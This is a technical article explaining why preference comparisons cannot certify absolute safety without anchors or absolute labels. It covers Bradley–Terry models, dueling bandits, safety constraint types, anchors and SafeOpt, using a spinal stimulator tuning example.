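# Learning from human preference comparisons under safety constraints: why constrained preference-based optimisation is hard

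## Comparisons, utilities and safety constraints

Preference-based optimisation searches for a good option by asking people which of two options they prefer, without measuring how good either one is. Researchers have applied it to search engines, recommender systems, medical devices and language models. Often the search must also respect a safety constraint, such as keeping pain below a limit or spending within a budget. Comparisons are hard to combine with such constraints because an answer to "which is better?" gives information about the difference between two options, whereas a limit usually concerns the level of a single option.

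A clinician tuning an implanted nerve stimulator for a patient with chronic pain can change the frequency, amplitude and width of the electrical pulses it sends to the spinal cord. In *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review of implanted stimulation devices, Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a "parameter explosion", with far too many combinations to try by hand. There is also no standard score for how well a setting works, so some teams have the patient try one setting, then another, and report which felt better. In this example, the clinician also has a rule that no setting may hurt too much.

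Both parts of the example occur in practice. *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes a study of people with complete spinal cord injuries in which clinicians loaded the stimulator at each follow-up visit with 15 combinations of frequency and pulse width. Participants used one combination for a day, then recorded whether they preferred it to the previous day's. For pain, *Exploratory evaluation of spinal cord stimulation with dynamic pulse patterns* describes tests in which researchers raised the current from zero, had the patient assess the sensation, then raised it further to the most the patient could tolerate. They recorded that level as the "discomfort threshold". Overstimulation can also do harm later. According to *Closed-loop SCS and sensing*, patients who tire of adjusting the device may turn it down permanently, settle for too weak a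 dose and eventually abandon the therapy.

### Why comparisons and not ratings

A comparison needs no shared scale. If the clinician asked for a score out of ten instead, it would be hard to know what a six meant. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out that even after careful training, rating scales vary between participants, and within one participant from day to day.

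*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings twice using the same aesthetic criteria, once with scores from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the gap persisted when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. For computer-generated gestures, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) also found comparisons more reliable and a little quicker, at 25 seconds each against 31 for ratings.

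Comparisons do not always have this advantage. In machine translation, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found ratings and comparisons about equally reliable, and ratings easier to learn from. A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), reports agreement of 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, after some filtering of inconsistent raters and disputed items. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Perhaps ratings do well here because a translation can be plainly wrong, which gives the scale natural reference points, while a tingling sensation or a painting offers none. If this guess is right, the patient with the stimulator would be a good candidate for comparisons.

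Ratings supply absolute levels, which comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues found that comparisons ordered the paintings well but left the scores in arbitrary units. They therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as anchors, meaning options whose absolute level is known. With anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them.

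### Utility and the Bradley–Terry model

Utility is the hidden number that expresses how good an option is to the person judging it. Write f(A) for the utility of setting A. The clinician never sees f(A), and the patient's answers are an imperfect guide to it: given the same two settings on another day, the patient may answer the other way. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, links the answers to the utilities by assuming that

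P(A beats B) = σ(f(A) − f(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A small gap in utility produces divided answers and a large one produces nearly unanimous answers.

| Utility gap f(A) − f(B) | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

The size of a gap can be estimated only because people's answers are inconsistent. If A wins 73 out of 100 comparisons with B, the clinician can infer a gap of about 1. If B beats C at the same rate, the two gaps add up to about 2, so the model implies that A would beat C about 88 times in 100, even if no patient has compared those two. In practice, a program estimates the utilities of all options at once by finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable.

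The model's prediction about A and C could be wrong, because real patients may not answer as if each setting had a single number.

The curve also flattens as the gap grows. Moving from a gap of 0 to 1 changes the win probability by 23 percentage points, while moving from 2 to 3 changes it by 7. Duels between very unequal settings therefore quickly show which is better but give little information about how much better. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) account for this with a constant κ, the slope of the curve at the largest gap they allow. κ is about 0.10 for a largest gap of 2 and below 0.02 for a gap of 4. Their bounds on how much the learner loses grow as κ shrinks.

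Only gaps enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability at all, a property known as shift invariance.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models in much the same way. Developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of a model's responses, then use that reward to train the model. The reward serves as the utility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the recorded preference depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

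### The dueling bandit and its regret

A bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is a repeated choice among options of unknown quality. In the ordinary version the learner, meaning the algorithm that chooses, receives a numerical reward for each choice. In a dueling bandit it sees only a winner. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, a survey of the field, describe the procedure, which in the clinic would go as follows:

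1. The learner picks two settings, x and y, from those available. They may be the same setting.
2. The patient tries both and names the better one.
3. The learner records the winner, revises its estimates and starts the next round.

The patient feels both settings, so both should count when the clinician asks what the learning has cost. If x* is the best setting, the regret of one round is

f(x*) − ½(f(x) + f(y)),

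and regret without further qualification means the sum over all rounds. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for settings A, B and C, a duel between B and C costs 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Where there is a safety constraint, the benchmark x* is the best *permitted* setting, since nobody should blame the learner for passing over a better one that hurts.

Some researchers use a different definition, which replaces utility gaps with the amount by which the best option's win probability exceeds one half. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, also list a strict version that counts only the worse option of the pair and a lenient one that counts only the better. The lenient version suits a shopper who sees two products and buys one, but it is less suitable for a patient who must feel both of the pulses being compared.

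The learner cannot observe its own regret. Sui and colleagues give an example with six options in which A is the best and the learner compares B with E. The round's regret depends on how often A would beat B and how often A would beat E, but the learner only sees whether B or E won. A round has zero regret only when the learner compares the best option with itself, and the result is then a coin flip that carries no information. The learner must therefore incur some regret to learn anything. The usual aim is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, for instance like √T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

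### Two ways to be the best

If every option has a utility and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best option is the one with the highest utility. Without that assumption, "best" has to be defined using only a preference matrix, the table of how often each option beats each other option.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The Borda score of an option is its average probability of winning against the others, and the Borda winner has the highest score. The two can differ, as in this three-setting version of an example from Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*:

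| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.510 |
| B wins | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| C wins | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 |

Setting A is the Condorcet winner because it narrowly beats both B and C. Setting B loses narrowly to A but always beats C, so it is the Borda winner by a wide margin. No set of utilities could produce this matrix under Bradley–Terry. A beats B and C by the same small margin, so B and C would need equal utilities, which is inconsistent with B always beating C.

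If A's chance of beating C falls from 0.51 to 0.49, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner. The Borda scores hardly change, and B still leads. Jamieson and colleagues prefer the Borda winner because of this stability and because one always exists; they found no Condorcet winner in a large set of web-search data. But if the two differ, the Condorcet winner by definition beats the Borda winner head to head, and it is hard to tell a patient that the best setting is one they like slightly less than another. Researchers have not settled on one definition of the best option. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), which extends duels to contests among several options at once, treats both.

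The simplest way to estimate an option's Borda score is to duel it against opponents drawn uniformly at random. This is awkward under safety constraints because, in the clinic, a random opponent may be a setting that hurts the patient.

### Exploration and confidence bounds

A learner that always offers the setting with the best record so far may never discover a better one, and a learner that keeps trying new settings never lets the patient enjoy the good ones. Most algorithms manage this trade-off with confidence bounds. Suppose A has beaten B in 14 duels out of 20, a rate of 0.70. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 1.00, which leaves open that B is better. After 140 wins in 200 duels the interval is 0.60 to 0.80, and the learner can treat A as better than B. (Real algorithms use somewhat wider intervals, because they look at the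 results after every round and choose the next duel accordingly.)

Many algorithms then use the upper end of the interval to choose which options to compare. Relative Upper Confidence Bound, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe, keeps every option that could still be the Condorcet winner if all its win rates were as high as the data allow. It picks one of these at random and compares it with the opponent whose chance of beating it has the highest upper bound. Options the algorithm has little data on can therefore still be picked until the data rule them out.

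Checking safety requires the pessimistic end of the interval. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) combines optimism and pessimism in one algorithm for ordinary bandits with numerical feedback. The algorithm keeps a set of parameter values compatible with the data. It counts an action as safe only if the action would be safe under every value in the set, and among the safe actions it chooses the one that looks best under the most favourable value. This safety test is a simple example of a safety certificate, a bound computed from data which shows, with a stated probability, that an option or a run of choices meets the constraint.

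Frequency and pulse width vary continuously, so the clinician cannot compare every pair of settings. A Gaussian process, which is a probability model over functions, gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at every setting. It usually treats nearby settings as similar, so a comparison involving 40 hertz also reduces the uncertainty at 45 hertz.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) applies such a model to comparisons by placing a Gaussian process on the utility gap between the two settings in each possible duel and passing it through the same σ curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The search repeatedly fits the model, chooses the most useful duel, runs it and adds the result to the data. For pure exploration, it chooses the duel whose win probability is most uncertain under the model. This uncertainty shrinks as results come in, whereas the outcome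 of a duel between two equally good settings remains unpredictable even after a hundred duels, so a learner that chose duels for their unpredictable outcomes could keep returning to the same tie.

### Five kinds of safety constraint

"Safe" can mean different things in this literature, and an algorithm that is safe in one sense may be useless in another. Let h(x) be the harm that setting x causes, here pain on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose the clinician will accept at most 4.

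| Constraint | Condition | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Every option tried | h(x) ≤ 4 for both options in every round | The patient never feels a setting above pain level 4 |
| Running total near a baseline | At every round, total performance so far ≥ (1 − α) × the baseline's total | Relief so far is at least 90% of what the old setting would have given |
| Resource budget | Total consumption ≤ B | Testing ends when the patient's 20 hours run out |
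| Average cost | Expected cost ≤ a limit | Pain may exceed 4 at times if it averages 4 or less |
| Final choice only | h(recommended option) ≤ 4 | Only the setting the patient takes home has to meet the limit |

The baseline in the second row is a trusted existing option or policy. With α = 0.1, the learner's total over fifty rounds can fall short of the baseline's by as much as the baseline would deliver in five rounds, which leaves room for exploration. In the numerical-reward algorithms that *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reviews, the learner selects a candidate action, checks whether the running total would still meet the constraint after taking it, and plays the baseline if not.

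Under a resource budget, often called a knapsack constraint, each choice consumes some amount of a limited resource. The learner's goal is to achieve as much as possible before the resource runs out.

The average-cost constraint is the most common kind in much of reinforcement learning. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) survey seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They attribute this one's popularity to expected cost having the same mathematical form as expected reward, which lets an algorithm add the two together with a weight on the cost. The algorithm raises this weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, while the constraint is violated. They give Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, as an example of balancing helpfulness against harm.

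A final-choice constraint belongs to what bandit researchers call pure exploration, where the learner runs comparisons, stops and recommends an option. Every comparison counts the same, however bad the options in it. That could be reasonable if a clinician stands by to switch the device off during testing, but it would not be if the patient had to endure a bad setting at home for a day.

Requiring every option tried to be safe is the strictest of the five constraints. If each setting's pain level is at most 4, so is the average, and so is the level of the final choice, provided the patient has tried it. Similarly, a learner that stays within 10% of the baseline in each round stays within 10% overall, and one that uses at most B/T in each of T rounds never exceeds B. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, good rounds can offset bad ones in a sum or average, so nine settings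 at pain level 2 and one at 8 average 2.6, which is under the limit, even though the patient has experienced an 8. This ranking assumes that all the constraints concern the same quantity, since a limit on pain implies nothing about hours of testing.

An average constraint can still be quite strong when the cost counts violations and the limit is tiny. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. If the cost is the number of unsafe events over the whole run and its expected value is at most 0.05, the chance of any unsafe event is at most 5%. An average constraint is weak when the cost is a score in which mild rounds can offset severe ones.

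Strict safety constraints slow learning because the learner knows almost nothing at first, so it must start from options that are safe on prior grounds and widen the set slowly. Amani and colleagues prove a regret bound for their algorithm that grows like √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, when the best safe action leaves some known slack below the limit. The bound rises to T^(2/3) when the best action sits exactly on the limit. Over a million rounds, the two bounds are about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Even under strict constraints, safety holds only with high probability, because the learner infers it from noisy data.

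### Where the comparisons enter

Comparisons can supply the objective, the constraint, or both, and the difficulty of certifying safety depends heavily on which.

If comparisons supply only the objective, the patient compares settings for relief while the clinician measures the pain limit separately, say by raising the current until the patient asks to stop. The learner then has the absolute measurement that the constraint needs. Comparisons could instead supply only the constraint. In the spinal injury study, clinicians chose the electrode configuration by measuring movement and muscle signals. Had they also asked "which of these two hurt more?" and nothing else about pain, they would have had a numerical objective but only comparisons for the constraint. They would have known which setting hurt more, but not whether either was tolerable.

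Deb and colleagues study a learner that must use the same comparisons both to improve on a trusted baseline and to show that it has not fallen too far behind that baseline. They score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, and write the safety constraint in terms of that score. The score depends only on differences in utility between options, and they do not try to recover absolute utility from the comparisons.

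## Why comparisons alone cannot show that an option is safe

Suppose three stimulator settings, A, B and C, have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the clinician will accept only a setting with a utility of at least 1.5. A passes and the other two fail. Subtracting 2 from every utility doesn't change which setting is preferred in any comparison, but all three settings now fail the same limit.

| | High world | Low world |
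|---|---|---|
| Utilities of A, B and C | 2, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Probability that A beats B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability that B beats C | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability that A beats C | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Settings at or above 1.5 | A | none |

The gaps are the same in both worlds, so the patient's answers follow the same pattern. Shift invariance doesn't matter when the clinician only wants the best setting, because A is best in both. But in the low world even A is unacceptable, and the clinician cannot tell this from the answers.

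### The two-worlds argument

No learner can tell the two worlds apart, however it chooses its duels and however many it runs. To prove this, we run an arbitrary learner, possibly one that makes random choices, in both worlds.

1. Before the first duel the learner has no data, so it picks each possible pair with the same probability in both worlds.
2. Whichever pair it picks, the gap between the two settings is the same in both worlds, so each setting has the same chance of winning.
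3. The learner's next choice depends only on what it has seen so far. After any given history it therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the next duel again has the same odds.
4. Repeating this step shows that every possible history of T duels is equally probable in the two worlds.

The decision to certify A depends only on the history, so it also has the same probability in both worlds. Suppose the clinician requires that the probability of certifying an unsafe setting be at most δ. A is unsafe in the low world, so the learner certifies it there with probability at most δ. The same bound must then hold in the high world, where A is safe. With δ = 0.05, a learner that ignored the patient and certified A at random 5% of the time would do just as well.

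This bound does not depend on the number of duels T. A million duels would give a very precise estimate of the gap between A and B, which is 1, but no information about the level of either.

The argument is an extreme case of a general inequality from Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. For a dueling bandit, with each pair of settings treated as one thing to try, it takes the form

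Σ E[N(pair)] × KL(pair) ≥ kl(p, p′).

N(pair) is the number of times the learner runs that duel. KL(pair) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the duel's odds differ between the two worlds and is zero when they are identical. On the right, p and p′ are the probabilities of some event, such as "the learner certifies A", in each world, and kl is the same divergence applied to them. Here every divergence is zero, so the left side is zero however large N becomes, and p must equal p′. A small but nonzero divergence would normally mean only that the learner needs more duels. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) restates an earlier version of the inequality that also covers a learner that chooses when to stop.

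This argument applies to any model in which the answers depend only on differences between utilities, not just to the Bradley–Terry model with its σ curve. Richer answers don't help if they also depend only on these differences. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that learns the strength of each preference as well as its direction, but even if we knew every strength exactly, all the utilities could shift by the same amount without changing the answers.

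Prior knowledge can help, but only to a limited extent. Deb and colleagues construct an example in which each option has a single feature u between 0 and 1 and a true utility of ½ + gu, where g is at most ¼. A utility of gu would give identical comparison probabilities. Knowing in advance that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 does not help the learner tell the two apart, because both satisfy this condition. It would do so only if the options' utilities nearly filled the range. For example, if comparisons showed that the best and worst options were 0.9 apart, the worst could not be above 0.1.

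The same example shows why the utility levels in a fitted model can be misleading. The estimator that Deb and colleagues use includes a penalty on large parameters, a routine way to keep estimates stable. Since the data contain no information about the constant ½, the penalty alone determines its estimate and sets it to exactly zero. The fitted model therefore assigns every option a definite utility, but the level of those utilities comes from the penalty. Deb and colleagues use this example to show that a standard safety test that relies on such levels can reject good options indefinitely.

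### How many numbers are missing

If the Bradley–Terry model is right and the comparisons link all the options, they determine the options' utilities up to one shared additive constant. Fixing the utility of any one option then fixes all the others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition for such utilities to exist in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. The log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle. For example, if they are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be −2 for C over A.

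The proviso about linking matters because many comparisons are made only within a group. A patient can compare two settings on their own stimulator, but they can't feel another patient's pulses. Each patient's utilities therefore have their own unknown constant, so each patient needs a separate anchor. The same problem arises across prompts for language models, since people nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt.

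Adding a different constant c(x) to all of a reward model's scores for each prompt x leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much these constants matter in practice. They pooled responses to several hundred prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and checked how helpful people had rated them on a scale from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six main reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The responses selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

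A training experiment in the same paper shows that a model can be more accurate on comparisons and still select lower-rated responses. Two models were matched except that one also learned the average rating of the responses to each prompt. The model that did not learn these averages was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.118 points lower on average.

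Three of the six reward models were trained on comparisons alone, and subtracting the averages reduced their performance by 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their constants must therefore have carried information about quality, even though the training data did not determine them, presumably because a single network scores every prompt and what it learns about good answers to one prompt carries over to others. That information is useful for selecting data but is a poor basis for a safety certificate, because the comparisons would have looked the same if the constants had been wrong.

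An explicit assumption about the structure of utility can reduce the number of anchors needed. Suppose utility depends only on the strength of the current at the nerve, which varies both between settings and between patients. We can then use comparisons within patients to estimate how much each unit of current changes utility, and use that estimate to compare settings across patients, so one anchor is enough for everyone. But one anchor is not enough if utility also depends on age. A patient is the same age for both settings in a duel, so the effect of age cancels out of every comparison and can't be estimated however many comparisons we collect.

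### Asking which option is safer

So far the limit has applied to utility, but more often it applies to something else, such as pain. The clinician could ask directly which of two settings hurt more. Suppose the answers follow the same model, with the pain level h in place of utility. Settings with pain levels of 1, 2 and 3 are all within a limit of 4. Adding 4 to each level puts all three settings over the limit but leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged. Asking which setting gives more relief as well does not help, because shifting h does not affect relief.

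Skipping the question about pain and assuming that patients prefer the safer option would be worse still. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which a clinician chose between two answers and also rated both on safety. On any one safety criterion, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of cases. In 19.8% of cases, it scored no higher on any criterion. The preferred answer is therefore often rated no safer than the other, though these figures overstate the conflict between preference and safety because they include ties, and two equally safe answers are no cause for alarm.

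In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) asked about safety alone. They trained simulated robots from recorded runs, some of which had exceeded a budget for unsafe behaviour. A labeller compared short clips and said which looked safer, and a network learned to score each moment so that safer clips had higher totals. Because the clips were all the same length, adding a constant to every moment's score would change both totals equally and leave the comparison unchanged. The scores could therefore rank whole runs by safety, but could not show where in the ranking runs began to exceed the budget. They needed a different kind of answer to find that point.

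### What restores certification

The impossibility proof assumes that every question has the same answers in both worlds and that the set of safe options differs between them. An anchor or an absolute label makes the first assumption false, and restating the constraint as a difference makes the second false.

Comparisons can show how safe an option is if one of the options is an anchor, meaning its utility is already known. Suppose the clinician has a setting D whose utility is exactly 1.5 in both the high and low worlds. A beats D with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62 in the high world and σ(−1.5) = 0.18 in the low world, so a few dozen duels between them would usually show which world the clinician is in. More generally, an option's utility is the anchor's known utility plus the gap between the two, which can be estimated from comparisons.

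Health economists have long faced this problem when valuing states of ill health. They ask people to choose between descriptions of two lives, and as *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* explains, the choices give the relative distances between health states but no absolute values. Economists want a scale on which being dead is 0 and full health is 1, so they need more information to anchor it. In *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020) got this information by also asking 1,450 members of the British public to rate three states, including being dead, on a visual scale. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong* tried three anchoring methods and rejected the simplest, which relies on the measured value of a single state.

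The scale from 0 to 1 needs two fixed points because it has its own zero and its own unit. A limit such as "pain at most 4 out of 10" also needs two, since Bradley–Terry utilities are in units of log-odds and nobody knows in advance how many of these units equal one point of pain. An anchor exactly at the limit removes the need for a second point, because the clinician then needs to know only which side of the anchor an option falls on.

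An anchor is only as reliable as our knowledge of its value. *Immediate Death* (Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues, 2025) compared two anchors using the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. The worst health state had a value of 0.34 when immediate death was set to 0, and −1.03 when a life of no duration was set to 0. Much of the discrepancy arose because people gave less weight to distant years. Adjusting for this changed the values to −0.21 and −0.54, and a separate interview method gave −0.61. Respondents did not treat immediate death as a zero, although the two assumptions sound equivalent. If the safety limit were 0, the analysis without the adjustment for distant years would have put the worst state well above the limit with one anchor and far below it with the other.

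**An absolute label.** The patient can say whether A was acceptable instead of comparing it with a known setting. This amounts to comparing A with an imagined option exactly at the limit. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) builds this into the comparison by letting people reject every response. Suppose that for one prompt, people choose the first of two responses 60% of the time, choose the second 30%, and reject both 10%. For another prompt, the figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. People choose the first response twice as often as the second in both cases, so ordinary comparisons would look identical. Rho and Lee score a response by the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting both. The first prompt's responses score 1.8 and 1.1, and the second's score −1.3 and −1.9. A positive score means that the response is acceptable.

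This gives each prompt its own zero, as the problem requires. But the zero is the point below which people would rather have no answer, and that may not match any safety limit. For example, a person might accept an answer that a doctor would consider dangerous.

Haroon and Fleming drew 200 recorded runs at random and obtained a yes-or-no label for whether each one exceeded the budget limit. Their procedure starts with the top 15% of runs as ranked by the comparisons, a group that includes about 30 of the labelled runs. If at most four of those 30 went over budget, the procedure certifies that no more than a quarter of the group is unsafe, with a 10% chance of error, and then tests a larger group. If the first group fails, the procedure certifies nothing.

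It issued certificates on four of fifteen tasks, although the robots it trained stayed within budget on average on twelve. A refusal therefore often meant that the evidence fell short of proof, rather than that the result was unsafe. The certificate covers only the recorded runs used for training, not the trained robot. The labels also came from the simulator's own cost function, so they contained none of the mistakes a person would make. Even so, the approach is attractive because it uses comparisons for ranking and needs only a modest number of absolute answers to set the cut-off.

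**A constraint on differences.** The clinician could drop the limit of 1.5 and instead require that a new setting be no more than 0.5 below the patient's old one. If the old setting is B, A exceeds it by 1 in both worlds and passes in both. Comparisons can show this because the constant cancels in the difference. Deb and colleagues take the same approach when they score each option by its probability of beating the best one. This scale has a fixed point, because the best option scores ½ by definition.

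This kind of constraint changes the meaning of "safe". In the low world, A and B both fall below 1.5, so a certificate that A is at least nearly as good as B is still true but offers the patient little reassurance. The constraint makes sense only when somebody already has good reason to trust the old setting.

### The price of an anchor

Suppose setting A is truly 0.2 better than an anchor placed exactly at the limit. It then wins with probability σ(0.2) = 0.55, and the clinician must rule out a true win rate of one half or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed win rate after n duels exceeds the true rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 and t to the margin of 0.0498 gives

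n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.0498²) ≈ 600.

The calculation is one-sided because certification needs only the lower end of the interval. The price rises steeply as the advantage shrinks.

| True advantage over the anchor | Win probability | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | about 10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | about 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | about 600 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | about 2,400 |

Six hundred duels is an optimistic estimate, because with that many the observed win rate reaches the threshold only about half the time. Raising the chance of success to 90% takes about 1,400. A better statistical method would need somewhat fewer duels, but not far fewer. Under the same requirements, the inequality of Garivier and colleagues shows that a learner that only compares A with the anchor needs at least 480 duels on average, whatever method it uses.

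Searching a continuous range of settings takes many more comparisons. The algorithm in Sharma, Jain and colleagues' *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) divides the range into regions and duels options from each against a common reference option. Without the common reference, a region that did well against a weak opponent could look better than one that did slightly less well against a strong opponent. For a region of width r, the algorithm uses 16 ln(T/δ)/r² duels, so halving the width quadruples the number. With T = 10,000 rounds in total and δ = 0.05, a region a quarter of the range wide takes about 3,100 duels. The reference option makes the regions comparable with one another, but it does not show whether any of them is safe, because its own level is unknown.

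### Why the anchor should be close to the limit

A clinician may prefer an anchor known to be very comfortable, so that the patient does not have to keep returning to a borderline setting. But the clinician must then measure how far below the anchor the new setting falls, which is harder when the gap is large because the σ curve flattens.

If two settings split 100 duels evenly, an exact 95% interval for the gap between them runs from −0.4 to 0.4. If one of them loses 95 of the 100, the interval runs from 2.1 to 4.1, which is more than twice as wide. If it loses all 100, the interval starts at 3.3 and has no upper bound. Suppose the anchor is 3 units above the limit. A setting that loses 95 of 100 duels to the anchor has an estimated gap of 2.9, which would make it just acceptable, but the interval also allows it to be a full unit below the limit.

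By Hoeffding's inequality, telling a utility gap of 3.0 from one of 3.2 takes about 22,000 duels, compared with 600 for telling 0 from 0.2. This exaggerates the difficulty because the inequality does not account for the smaller random variation in lopsided duels. A sharper method would still need about six times as many duels as it would near a gap of zero. Sharma and colleagues avoid most of the problem by assuming that no two options differ by more than 1 in utility, which keeps the slope of the curve between 0.20 and 0.25.

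An anchor near the limit is therefore much cheaper in duels, but the patient spends half of every duel on a barely acceptable setting.

### Two options for every answer

Each duel exposes the patient to two settings, so 600 duels mean 1,200 trials. If the constraint applies to every option tried, both settings in each duel have to satisfy it. In the spinal injury study, participants compared each day's setting with the previous day's. Alternating between a new setting and the anchor would therefore yield one answer a day, and 600 answers would take more than a year and a half.

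Direct comparisons also cannot show that A is safe before the patient tries it, because the patient has to try A to compare it with the anchor. Judging an untried setting safe therefore requires an assumption about how it relates to settings already tested. Sharma and colleagues assume that the utilities of two settings differ by no more than the distance between them. Under that assumption, once the clinician has shown that a setting's utility is at least 0.2 above the limit, every setting within a distance of 0.2 is safe to try. Showing a margin of 0.2 takes more duels than showing only that the setting is above the limit, and if the smoothness assumption is wrong, a setting judged safe could hurt the patient.

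When in doubt, a learner could choose the most cautious duel, which is to show the patient a trusted setting twice and ask which was better. Either answer is equally likely whatever the utilities are, so repeating this duel would not change any estimate. By contrast, a learner with numerical feedback gets another measurement of a trusted option each time it retreats to it. A dueling learner that retreats in this way stops learning just when, as Deb and colleagues point out, it is uncertain enough to need the retreat. To learn anything, it must pair the trusted setting with a different one, and if the safety limit applies to every option tried, that other setting must already have been certified safe.

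## When safety can be measured and only utility is compared

The clinician's task is much easier if every trial also returns a safety measurement, such as a pain score or a sensor reading, because the comparisons are then needed only to learn the objective. The learner must still judge a setting safe before the patient tries it. The algorithms that do this assume that similar settings are about equally safe, so a reading at one setting is also evidence about nearby settings.

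### How SafeOpt grows a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which the later work builds. This first version uses no comparisons. Each trial returns one noisy number, which serves as both the objective and the safety measure, and the algorithm looks for the highest value while avoiding settings whose value falls below a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) added separate functions for safety, because in robotics good performance and safety can conflict. For example, a controller that follows a path very closely may overshoot and exceed the robot's limits. The clinic also needs separate functions, one for relief and one for pain.

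Call 4 − h(x) the margin of setting x, meaning the number of points by which its pain falls short of the limit of 4. A setting is safe if its margin is zero or more. To decide which settings are safe, SafeOpt needs three things:

1. **A safe seed.** The clinician must know at least one safe setting in advance, or the learner has nowhere to start.
2. **A lower confidence bound on the margin.** A Gaussian process fitted to the readings gives a predicted margin μ(x) and an uncertainty s(x) at every setting. The lower bound is ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βs(x), where β sets how cautious the learner is.
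3. **A Lipschitz constant L.** This is the fastest rate at which the margin can change between one setting and another.

The learner adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where d is the distance between the two. In other words, it takes the pessimistic margin at x, subtracts the most that the margin could fall on the way to x′, and checks that the result is not negative.

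Suppose the clinician varies only the current, the seed is 2.0 milliamps (mA), and pain can rise by at most 2 points per mA. After a few readings at the seed, the estimated pain is 1.5, give or take 0.5. Pain at the seed is therefore at most 2.0, which leaves a margin of at least 2.0 below the limit of 4. Raising the current by 1.0 mA adds at most 2 points, so every current up to 3.0 mA is safe to try. The learner then takes readings at 3.0 mA and repeats the calculation.

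| Current tried | Estimated pain | Lower bound on margin | Distance cleared | Safe set now extends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 mA | 3.0 mA |
| 3.0 mA | 2.4 ± 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| 3.6 mA | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 mA | 3.8 mA |

The steps get shorter as the pain approaches the limit. More readings at 3.6 mA would narrow the uncertainty and let the learner treat a slightly wider range of currents as safe, but with noisy readings it always stops somewhat short of the true boundary.

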